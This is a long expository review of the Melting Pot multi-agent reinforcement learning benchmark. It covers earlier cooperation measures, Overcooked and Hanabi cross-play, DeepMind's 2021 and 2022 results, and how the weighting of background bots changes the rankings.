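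Fixed bots rule out any relationship in which both sides learn, such as two people working out a routine for a shared kitchen. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had already built partners that learn. Their "imitators" estimate how sociable other players' behaviour is, using either hand-written features of the game or a learned "niceness network", and get an internal reward for matching it. The other agents, called "innovators", optimise only their own reward, but they can gain from behaving sociably if the imitators learn to do the same.

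Melting Pot gives agents no credit for teaching a partner something that lasts beyond the episode. Its bots also don't learn to defend themselves, so an agent that finds a weakness in a bot's script can exploit it in every episode. Some contest entrants did this by prompting a reciprocator bot to clean and then only eating.

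## What earlier measures of cooperation could and could not show

Before 2021, researchers who studied social dilemmas usually trained a group of agents together and described what the group did. They rarely built bots. Most of their measures come from three DeepMind papers of 2017 and 2018, whose authors included several people who later helped create Melting Pot. Other researchers were already testing agents with unfamiliar partners, but mostly in games of pure competition or pure cooperation.

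### Measuring the game

In a matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and a table gives the payoffs. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. A social dilemma requires $R > P$, $R > S$, and either greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. These conditions are close to those for Clean Up. A further condition, $2R > T + S$, ensures that mutual cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear.

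A video game has no such table, because its players make many small moves instead of one choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, estimated the table from trained agents. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples, and a player hit twice by the other's beam is removed from the game for a while. Agents trained with plenty of apples and short removals seldom fired, while agents trained with few apples and long removals fired often. The researchers labelled these groups cooperators and defectors, paired them in every combination and averaged the rewards to fill in $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. When the result was a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

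Some of these agents met partners from other training runs, as in a Melting Pot scenario, but the researchers wanted to classify the game rather than score an agent. Each payoff is an average over many policies with the same label, so the table doesn't show which cooperator copes best with a defector. It also doesn't show how hard each behaviour is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks cooperated less in Gathering but more in Wolfpack, a hunting game that can also produce a Prisoner's Dilemma table. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues explain that the harder skill is hitting a rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

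Payoff tables become unwieldy in larger groups. Seven players choosing between two policies have $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of choices. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, tracks only the number of cooperators. It plots what one player would earn when $\ell$ others cooperate, either by cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, or by defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. The player does better by defecting wherever the second curve is higher. Hughes and colleagues used conditions on these two curves to identify Clean Up as a dilemma.

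The diagram also works for people. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) applied the same conditions to human players of Clean Up, who averaged 372.2 apples when everyone cooperated and 109.6 when everyone defected. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definition in games for language models.

A Schelling diagram is mathematically close to Melting Pot's main score. If the $\ell$ cooperators are the agents under evaluation and the defectors are bots, $R_c(\ell)$ is the focal per-capita return. However, researchers pick or modify both groups in a Schelling diagram to represent cooperation and defection. In Melting Pot, the bots are fixed, but anyone can supply the focal agents, which may cooperate, defect or do something in between.

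### Measuring the group

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced four measures of how a group fares. For $N$ agents in an episode of $T$ steps, where agent $i$ earns a total of $R^i$, they can be written as

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R^1 + \cdots + R^N\big], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|}{N\,(R^1 + \cdots + R^N)},$$

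$$S = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[t^1 + \cdots + t^N\big], \qquad P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{T}.$$

($S$ and $P$ here have nothing to do with the payoffs above.)

- **Efficiency**, $U$, is the group's total reward per step. The paper's text calls it an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps.
- **Equality**, $E$, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality that adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. Equality is 1 if everyone earns the same and $1/N$ if one agent earns everything.
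- **Sustainability**, $S$, is the average time at which agents collect rewards, where $t^i$ is the average for agent $i$. If they pick apples evenly over 1,000 steps, it is about 500. If they strip the orchard at an even pace in the first half, it is about 250.
- **Peace**, $P$, is the average number of agents in play. $K$ is the number of steps that agents spend out of the game after a beam hits them, added up over all agents, so if three of twelve agents are out on average, $P$ is 9.

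The measures tracked how behavior changed during training in a forerunner of Commons Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. Twelve agents learned side by side, each from its own reward. At first they wandered at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes they picked apples so well that they destroyed the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as when they were acting randomly. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered while peace declined, because the agents had learned to shoot one another, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time.

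Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for agents that shot others and agents that didn't. Late in training, an agent earned more reward by shooting, whatever the others did, although the average return was highest with seven non-shooters out of twelve. An observer who saw only the recovery in rewards might have concluded instead that the agents had learned restraint.

Hughes and colleagues also measured total reward, which they called collective return, and counted how much pollution a group cleaned up. In their version of Clean Up, they gave some agents a form of guilt, a penalty for having recently earned more than others. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned and the collective return was high. They acknowledged that these agents were "quite exploitable", because they cooperated successfully only in groups made up of guilty agents. They also warned that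 agents trained on a shared group reward overfit to their co-players.

Researchers already knew in 2018 about the weakness that Melting Pot tests for. But the agents in these experiments were scored with the partners they had learned alongside, and none of the measures quantified what would happen if those partners changed.

### Two populations with the same total

In a hypothetical comparison, each of two populations of four agents plays a game like Clean Up, first on its own and then with a free-riding bot in place of one agent.

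| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in self-play | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 160, 160, 60, 20 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.675 |
| Focal per-capita return with one free rider | 20 | 90 |

The six pairs of agents in B differ by 0, 100, 140, 100, 140 and 40, which adds up to 520. With four agents and a total of 400,

$$E = 1 - \frac{520}{4 \times 400} = 0.675.$$

Suppose A's agents clean in strict rotation, each waiting for the one before it to finish. When the bot never takes its turn, the others keep waiting and the river fills with pollution. B's agents share the work unfairly, but some of them clean whenever the river is dirty, so the group loses only the apples the bot eats. A researcher who compared total reward without the bot would see no difference between the populations, and one who also considered equality would choose A, even though B earns four and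 a half times as much when a free rider is present.

A better self-play measure wouldn't solve the problem. Another population could clean in the same rotation as A, but with agents that step in when somebody misses a turn. Nobody misses a turn in self-play, so both populations behave identically there and score the same on any measure of it. Their behavior differs only when somebody who doesn't clean joins them.

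The focal score has the opposite gap, since it doesn't measure how the focal players share their rewards. The equality measure that Leibo and colleagues suggest for the bots counts negative returns as zero, because the original formula divides by zero when gains and losses cancel out, as with returns of 50 and −50. They say the measure is 0 if a single bot earns everything, but their formula gives $1/m$, where $m$ here is the number of bots. Researchers could just as easily compute equality, sustainability and peace for the focal players in a scenario, which would show both how much the group earned among strangers and how it shared those rewards.

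Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Melting Pot still ranks training methods by one number because its designers wanted a clear way to compare them.

### Tournaments and ad hoc teams

The best-known early test with strangers used a social dilemma. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and every program played every other. In the first tournament, each match lasted 200 rounds and the whole round robin ran five times, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could learn from the results of the first.

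A program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won because programs were ranked by their own total points across all matches, and it earned steady rewards with many different partners. Melting Pot's main score likewise measures what the focal players earn, not whether they earn more than the bots.

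A tournament's result depends on who enters. Tit-for-tat's success also depended on the payoffs, the tournament's design and the criterion for winning. The code from Axelrod's second tournament survives, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) made all 63 strategies, including one that plays at random, available as partners in new experiments. But the programs face one partner at a time and choose between two moves, so researchers can't use them to test whether three agents will keep a river clean when four others won't help.

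In 2010, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues) challenged robotics researchers to build agents that can work with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Human teammates usually practise together, and designers usually give robots a common language or what Stone (2010) called a "locker room agreement". An ad hoc player, such as a robot joining an existing football team, has to work without this preparation alongside teammates that other people programmed.

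A test of ad hoc teamwork resembles a visitor scenario with a single focal player, and some of Melting Pot's Capture the Flag scenarios are explicitly tests of ad hoc teamwork. But ad hoc teammates want the same outcome, so the newcomer has to work out how they play but not whether they will take advantage of it. Ad hoc teamwork also tests one individual among strangers, whereas a resident scenario tests whether a whole group can cope with a few outsiders.

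### From opponents to teammates

Researchers had also tested agents with held-out players in competitive games. According to Leibo and colleagues, such tests were used successfully to measure generalization in Capture the Flag and StarCraft II agents. But good results against unfamiliar opponents are weak evidence of how well an agent cooperates. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two small examples.

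In the competitive example, an agent plans for the worst and picks a move that guarantees it 3 points. Its opponent makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent picks a move that will earn both players 8 points if its partner also plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. Unlike an opponent's errors, which help an agent, a partner's errors hurt it, especially if it has practised only with partners that don't make them.

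Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, and carry the soup to a counter for a shared reward of 20 points. In one of the five kitchens the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another neither can make soup alone.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained one model on each half to imitate human play. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other for testing. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small population and agents trained with the first human model.

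The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the held-out human model. Agents that had practised with the other human model did much better with the held-out one. For reference, the researchers also trained an agent directly with the test model, as DeepMind later did with its exploiters. That agent scored lower than self-play agents did together, because a clumsy partner limits the score any team can reach.

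They then paired the agents with 60 people. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. The overall effect of agent type was significant ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$) but smaller than in simulation. One likely reason is that people adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept walking into people until the people gave way. A fixed bot wouldn't have given way, so the same behavior would have lowered the score more.

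The researchers excluded 41 games from these results, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or deliberately got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = .06$). Excluding such players makes sense in a study of willing teammates, but Melting Pot also tests agents with players who won't cooperate.

Human models are easier to reuse than human volunteers but imperfect substitutes for them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how often each player cooked and delivered soup, and found that the models covered only part of the range of human play. The kitchens have limits too. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that most are small and put both cooks in the same room, and argues that harder tests should give the cooks different information. Researchers still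 use the original test, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores with human models in all five kitchens.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

Researchers can also find unfamiliar partners without human data, by pairing agents from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called this cross-play and applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. They try to play cards of five colours in order, for a shared score of up to 25 points.

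Agents that train together can turn these hints into a private code. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each convention works well among agents that share it.

To discourage such codes, Hu and colleagues changed the objective of training. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Their method, other-play, instead maximises

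$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where each $\phi$ relabels the game in a way that leaves its rules unchanged. In Hanabi, this means that the two players see the colours shuffled differently, so a code that depends on blue rather than red no longer works.

A simple game shows how this changes the best choice. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers, but which one is random, so agents from separate runs score an average of 0.11 together. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with a different value.

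For Hanabi, the researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random starting points per design. Every pair played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an added card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

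The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. These measured results show the same kind of hidden difference as the invented example.

In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. So a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with people, and the score depends heavily on how different the partners are.

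Results from three-player Hanabi show the same pattern. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents averaged 23.98 points in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how much such results depend on an agent's implementation details. Since 2021, other researchers have proposed more systematic ways of choosing the partners.

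Cross-play has two further limits as a general measure. Each training method supplies its own partners, so the scores of two methods don't come from the same test. And in a social dilemma, agents from separate runs may settle on the same bad outcome. If every run of a method produces agents that only eat apples, their cross-play and self-play scores will be equally low, and comparing them won't show whether the agents could have cooperated with a willing partner.

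### What Melting Pot combined

Most of Melting Pot's ingredients already existed by 2021:

| Test | Players' interests | Unfamiliar partners | Same partners for every method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | Mixed | Other entrants' programs | Yes, within a tournament |
| Ad hoc teamwork | Shared | Teammates that others programmed | Depends on the study |
| Overcooked | Shared | A held-out human model, or people | Yes, with the human model |
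| Hanabi cross-play | Shared | Agents from other runs of the same method | No |
| Melting Pot | Shared, mixed and opposed | Bots with chosen habits | Yes |

Leibo and colleagues claim that Melting Pot covers a broader range of interactions than earlier tests and focuses more explicitly on generalization. Earlier work supports this claim for the combination of Melting Pot's features rather than for any one of them. Axelrod had tested strangers in a dilemma, Overcooked had reusable partners, and researchers had varied the proportion of cooperators to draw Schelling diagrams. Melting Pot combined these in one public set of tests, where agents trained by any method face the same free riders, reciprocators and convention-followers, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority.

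The Overcooked and Hanabi researchers both checked their results with people. In Overcooked, people made up for some of the agents' faults, while in Hanabi, playing with people exposed a weakness that cross-play had largely missed. Melting Pot's designers gave up this check in their standard scenarios, which contain only bots, so a high score is evidence about human partners only to the extent that the bots behave like people.

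## What the benchmark runs found

DeepMind published two rounds of Melting Pot results, in 2021 and 2022. The algorithms are now old, so we can't infer much from the scores about what agents can do today. The results are still useful for seeing how the protocol works in practice, including where self-play and scenario scores diverge and where the scoring scale is misleading.

### The algorithms

Leibo and colleagues tested three reinforcement-learning algorithms in 2021, training each agent for a billion steps. A3C was a well-established general-purpose method, V-MPO was a newer one that had done very well in single-player tests, and OPRE was designed for games with several players.

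Leibo and colleagues trained two variants of each algorithm: selfish agents, which learned from their own rewards, and reward-sharing agents, which the papers call prosocial and which learned from the group's average reward. For comparison, they also ran a random agent and exploiters, which learned only from their own rewards.

The 2021 results come from a single training run for each combination of algorithm and substrate, so chance may explain some of the differences. For the 2022 release, Agapiou and colleagues trained each combination three times. They also renamed their A3C agent ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline), because it had changed so much from the original algorithm.

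### Agents that had met only cooperators

Sharing rewards during training is a common way to make agents cooperate, and it raised self-play scores in several social dilemmas. Across the whole suite, though, reward-sharing agents did worse than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with two games.

In Stag Hunt, eight players collect stag or hare tokens and then meet in pairs. With the payoffs that Agapiou and colleagues list, two stag hunters earn 4 points each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter earns 2 whatever the partner does. In Bach or Stravinsky, players need to make the same choice as their partner, but the two sides prefer different choices. The focal per-capita returns in 2021 were:

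| Game and partners | A3C, selfish | A3C, reward-sharing | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, reward-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, seven stag bots | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt, seven hare bots | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag Hunt, six reciprocators | 39.3 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 27.7 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, self-play | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
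| Bach or Stravinsky, first scenario | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, second scenario | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In self-play, the reward-sharing agents did about as well as the selfish ones, or better. Among bots, they did worse in every scenario. The same was true of V-MPO, although the scores in one scenario were close, at 2.3 and 2.2. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, even with only one training run per agent.

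Leibo and colleagues explain that the reward-sharing agents had trained only with partners who cooperated, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. The scores with seven hare bots fit this explanation well. A lone visitor there should give up on stags and hunt hare, but reward-sharing OPRE earned 2.4, not much more than the random agent's 1.3.

But defectors can't be the whole explanation. Reward-sharing OPRE also earned less than half as much as selfish OPRE among seven bots that all hunted stag, where no defector could exploit it. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, reward-sharing A3C agents earned 20.0 in self-play and selfish ones earned 7.1. As lone visitors among seven cooperators, the reward-sharing agents earned 5.7 and the selfish ones 30.9. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3, which can't account for a fivefold difference.

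Perhaps the reward-sharing agents took part in far fewer encounters. An agent that receives a share of everyone's reward can do well in training while others do the work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of reward sharing. Counting the encounters would show whether the problem applies here.

The selfish agents' success in Stag Hunt may not reflect much social skill either. Selfish A3C earned 29.8 in self-play, 28.6 among hare bots and 34.2 among stag bots. Agents that nearly always hunted hare would also score fairly steadily, because hare gives the same reward with any partner. An exploiter earned 65.9 among the stag bots, so the selfish agents missed about half of the available reward. Selfish training didn't prevent overfitting in the second Bach or Stravinsky scenario, where selfish A3C fell to 1.7 while the exploiter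 earned 6.5.

### Clean Up and other dilemmas

Clean Up was the main exception. Leibo and colleagues report that only reward-sharing agents learned to play it significantly better than at random. Some of the 2021 returns were:

| Agents | Self-play | With four altruists | With three free riders | With one reciprocator | Copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
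| OPRE, selfish | 0.0 | 330.6 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 0.0 | 280.5 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 0.9 |
| A3C, reward-sharing | 36.9 | 380.3 | 3.5 | 144.9 | 20.9 |
| OPRE, reward-sharing | 72.8 | 290.7 | 18.7 | 124.9 | 16.7 |
| V-MPO, reward-sharing | 188.6 | 354.5 | 28.4 | 250.5 | 13.5 |
| Exploiter | – | 722.6 | 0.0 | 160.3 | – |

Selfish agents earned no reward when they played with each other, presumably because nobody cleaned the river. A researcher with only the self-play scores would have ranked the three selfish algorithms equal. Among altruists who cleaned the river, selfish OPRE earned more than three times as much as selfish A3C, and more than reward-sharing OPRE.

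Reward sharing helped most when the focal players had to clean. Even so, the best population's return fell from 188.6 in self-play to 28.4 with three free riders. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and cooperation according to the situation.

The last column shows scores in universalization mode. Reward-sharing V-MPO fell from 188.6 to 13.5, so its success in self-play depended on different agents doing different jobs. Selfish V-MPO fell from 185.6 to 6.9 in Metabolic Cycles, where OPRE also dropped sharply, but only from 177.6 to 138.0 in Branched Chain Reaction, the other chemistry game. Whether agents specialize therefore depends on the game as well as the algorithm.

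In Commons Harvest: Open, the benefit of reward sharing depended on how many unfamiliar bots joined. In self-play, selfish agents earned about 16, little more than half the random agent's 30.0, because they stripped the orchard before it could regrow. Reward-sharing agents earned between 51.2 and 65.7. Their returns fell to between 16.4 and 24.5 when two destructive bots joined, and to between 5.5 and 13.4 with six, below those of the selfish agents. The selfish agents still earned about 16 in both cases because they had no restraint for the bots to exploit.

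Agents with low focal scores can still benefit others, as the reward-sharing agents usually did by raising the bots' returns. In Chicken, they greatly raised the bots' average return but made the bots' returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest this happened because not every bot could find a reward-sharing player to partner with or exploit.

### When the reference points fail

DeepMind's normalized scores are easy to misread because, in some scenarios, 0 does not mean random play and 1 does not mean something close to the best possible.

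In the 2021 game Collaborative Cooking: Passable, none of the trained populations earned a single point in self-play. In one scenario with bots, selfish A3C earned 252.2, which looks like a great improvement until one sees that the random agent earned 247.8. The bots were evidently doing the cooking. The worst agent was selfish V-MPO, with 161.5, and the best was the exploiter, with 268.0. On the normalized scale, the random agent therefore scores

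$$\frac{247.8 - 161.5}{268.0 - 161.5} = 0.81.$$

A reader who saw only the 0.81 might think the random agent had nearly mastered the game. The random agent's success alongside the skilled chef in the 2022 cooking games could be similarly misleading.

The scale's upper reference can also be unreliable. In Clean Up with three free riders, reward-sharing V-MPO scores 1 because it collected 28.4 apples per player, the most of any agent. The exploiter earned nothing because it was trained to maximize its own reward and the situation required cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards among themselves might give a better upper reference in such games.

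Exploiters can also fail because the bots are too strong. In King of the Hill, where two teams fight over a central area, an exploiter faces skilled opponents from the start of training and may never win often enough to learn. Agents in self-play start against other untrained agents, and their opponents improve as they do. In one scenario, V-MPO scored 627.8, while the exploiter scored −991.1, about the same as the random agent.

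For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, and they warn that normalized scores in such cases look artificially high. Five of the 16 come from a two-player version of Running with Scissors, where they trained an OPRE exploiter as a replacement and it did well. The other 11 are four cooking scenarios, three from King of the Hill and one each from four other games. The 16 are a small part of a suite of over 250 scenarios.

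Normalised scores in Coins were misleading because the random agent, which sets the bottom of the scale, earned a large negative score. It collects too few coins to make up for the points it loses when its partner takes coins of its colour. If, to use invented figures, the random agent earned −190, the best agent earned 10, and a trained agent that never cooperated earned 0, the trained agent would score $190/200 = 0.95$. All the algorithms therefore appeared to do well in Coins, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

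These problems distort averages across scenarios and make it hard to tell from a normalized score how well an agent played. It therefore helps to check the raw returns of the random agent and the exploiter alongside the normalized score.

### A different ranking in 2022

In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. All three did about equally well in games that mix cooperation and competition, but V-MPO scored higher than the others in competitive games such as King of the Hill. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last to first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE.

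Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was PopArt, a component that rescales an agent's estimates of future reward during training. Rewards differ enormously between substrates, and PopArt lets one set of training settings work for all of them. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three had it in 2022.

This explanation is a hypothesis, not the result of a controlled comparison. The substrates, bots and scenarios had also changed, and the researchers had to readjust the agents' settings for the new computing setup. OPRE may also have done worse because it averaged what it learned in training about all the other players, which probably works poorly in large groups. Agapiou and colleagues hadn't tuned the algorithms carefully and ask readers not to treat the scores as a definitive ranking. If PopArt was the cause, the ranking depended more on an engineering detail than on how the algorithms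 handle other players.

Reward-sharing agents again did worse overall in 2022, and again were the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. But they also did best in Stag Hunt, one of the two games Leibo and colleagues had used to show how reward sharing fails. Results on the new tests still supported the general warning about overfitting, but no longer supported one of its main examples. With strangers, every algorithm scored very close to random in Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag.

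### Later work that kept the scenarios

Some later researchers adopted both halves of the protocol, training in the substrate and testing among bots. *RPM* (2022), an early example, introduced a method that saves policies at different skill levels during training and brings them back as partners in later episodes. Its agents trained for 200 million frames and then played in Melting Pot's evaluation scenarios. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) released *marl-jax*, software for training a population of agents and testing how well it generalizes to diverse background agents.

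In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed MRDG, which adjusts part of an agent's neural network during play, based on estimates of what the other players are doing. They trained agents on six Melting Pot substrates and tested them on one scenario from each. In Clean Up, MRDG averaged 233 and RPM 152. In Stag Hunt, MRDG averaged 14.6 and RPM 13.7, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

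A single scenario is a small sample of a substrate. In 2021, reward-sharing V-MPO scored from 28.4 to 354.5 in Clean Up, depending on which bots it played with. The ranking of methods may well change between scenarios too.

*Molten Pot*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adapts the suite for agents that learn only from recordings of play. It covers five substrates and 47 scenarios, with about a terabyte of recordings. In one of its three settings, agents face social situations kept out of the training data. The other two use recordings from the test scenarios, which Melting Pot's rules would forbid. Four standard algorithms had clear difficulty learning robust social behaviour from the recordings.

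### Later work that kept only the substrates

Other researchers used Melting Pot's games without testing their agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tests agents that communicate while learning to predict their surroundings, states that its experiments measure cooperation within a team and exclude the test scenarios. The paper calls the four games themselves "scenarios", so a study that uses the word may not have tested its agents with bots.

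The term "held-out" can be just as misleading. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026) used three substrates to test video-game characters that follow written descriptions of their personality. In the main test, a program matched a character's behaviour to its description 3.4 to 4.9 times as often as chance. Some descriptions were held out of training, but there was no background population.

The most ambitious reuse is *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine games derived mainly from Melting Pot 2.0. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026, and Joel Leibo, the lead author of the first Melting Pot paper, co-wrote it. SocialJax has no background populations and scores algorithms by their returns in training and by a separate measure of cooperation for each game, such as the number of river tiles cleaned.

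Guo and colleagues rewrote the games to run on graphics processors, mainly to make training faster. A billion steps of Coins take less than three hours in their version. They estimate that the same training would take about 150 hours with one public training program for Melting Pot and 1,300 hours with another. They also point out that DeepMind never released the code for the agents in its published results, which makes those results hard to reproduce.

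SocialJax sometimes puts separately trained agents together. To draw Schelling diagrams, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on individual rewards. In Commons Harvest: Open, a single selfish agent severely reduced the other agents' returns. Guo and colleagues used these mixtures to confirm that the games are social dilemmas, not to rank the algorithms.

One result from Guo and colleagues may help explain why reward sharing failed in 2021. They varied how much an agent valued other players' rewards relative to its own. In Clean Up, agents that ignored others' rewards earned nothing, agents that valued them half as much as their own earned 1,780, and agents that valued them equally earned 970. They suggest that keeping some self-interest makes it easier for agents to learn which of their own actions lead to reward. However, these are self-play scores,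 so they don't show whether partly selfish agents would also do better among free riders.

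## How the choice and weighting of partners decide the ranking

Melting Pot averages a population's results over a fixed set of bots, so the score measures how well the agents do with those bots in those proportions. A different mix of partners can produce a different winner, even if every agent behaves as before.

### A prisoner's dilemma with three bots

In a hypothetical test, three candidates play a prisoner's dilemma. One always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat and one always defects. Each plays a ten-round match against a cooperator, a defector and a grim reciprocator, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the match. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

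Against the reciprocator, always defecting earns 5 points in the opening round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 1.4 per round. Tit-for-tat earns nothing from the defector in the opening round and 1 point in each later round, or 0.9 per round. The points per round are:

| Candidate | With the cooperator | With the defector | With the reciprocator | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on the reciprocator |
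|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Always defect | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.47 | 2.20 |

With equal weights, always defecting wins. With half the weight on the reciprocator, tit-for-tat wins and always defecting comes last.

If the cooperator, defector and reciprocator have weights $w_C$, $w_D$ and $w_G$, tit-for-tat's lead over always defecting is

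$$1.6\,w_G - 2\,w_C - 0.1\,w_D.$$

The defector hardly affects the ranking. Tit-for-tat wins if the reciprocator has a little more than 1.25 times the cooperator's weight. A designer who includes one of each therefore makes an assumption, perhaps unintentionally, about the ratio of people who retaliate to people who never do.

The same thing can happen with real Melting Pot scores. In three of the 2021 Clean Up scenarios, the partners are respectively four altruists, three free riders and one reciprocator. Reward-sharing OPRE averaged 144.8 apples across the three scenarios, and selfish OPRE averaged 135.8. If the altruist scenario counts twice, selfish OPRE leads by 184.5 to 181.3. These agents come from single training runs, so neither lead means much, but a reader relying on the averages would draw opposite conclusions about reward sharing depending on the weighting.

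### Duplicates and hidden weights

A designer could arrive at the second set of weights in the prisoner's dilemma just by adding another grim reciprocator and counting all four bots equally. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* how such duplicates distort an average. In their example, agent A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, so none is better than the others. If a copy of C is added, A loses to two opponents and B beats two, so the average puts B first and A last.

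Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Clean Up's two turn-taking scenarios, for example, give turn-taking a double share of an equal average.

Normalization also weights the scenarios. The best return in the 2021 Clean Up scenarios was 28.4 apples with three free riders and 722.6 with four altruists, so one extra apple among the free riders raises the normalized score over 20 times as much as one among the altruists. This weighting is a choice, though it may be a sensible one, since apples are much harder to get among free riders.

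Balduzzi and colleagues propose calculating the weights instead, with a method called Nash averaging. It uses a game in which one player picks agents to get a high score and the other picks tasks to keep the score low. Each player may spread its choice over several options. The weights are the task player's choice at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own choice. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. In the A, B and C example, where both players pick agents, the two copies of C split C's one-third share and all the agents tie, as they should.

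The researchers reanalysed published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. With Nash averaging, the human tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time. The 2019 paper *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used Nash averaging to choose test partners, keeping three of ten candidate teams.

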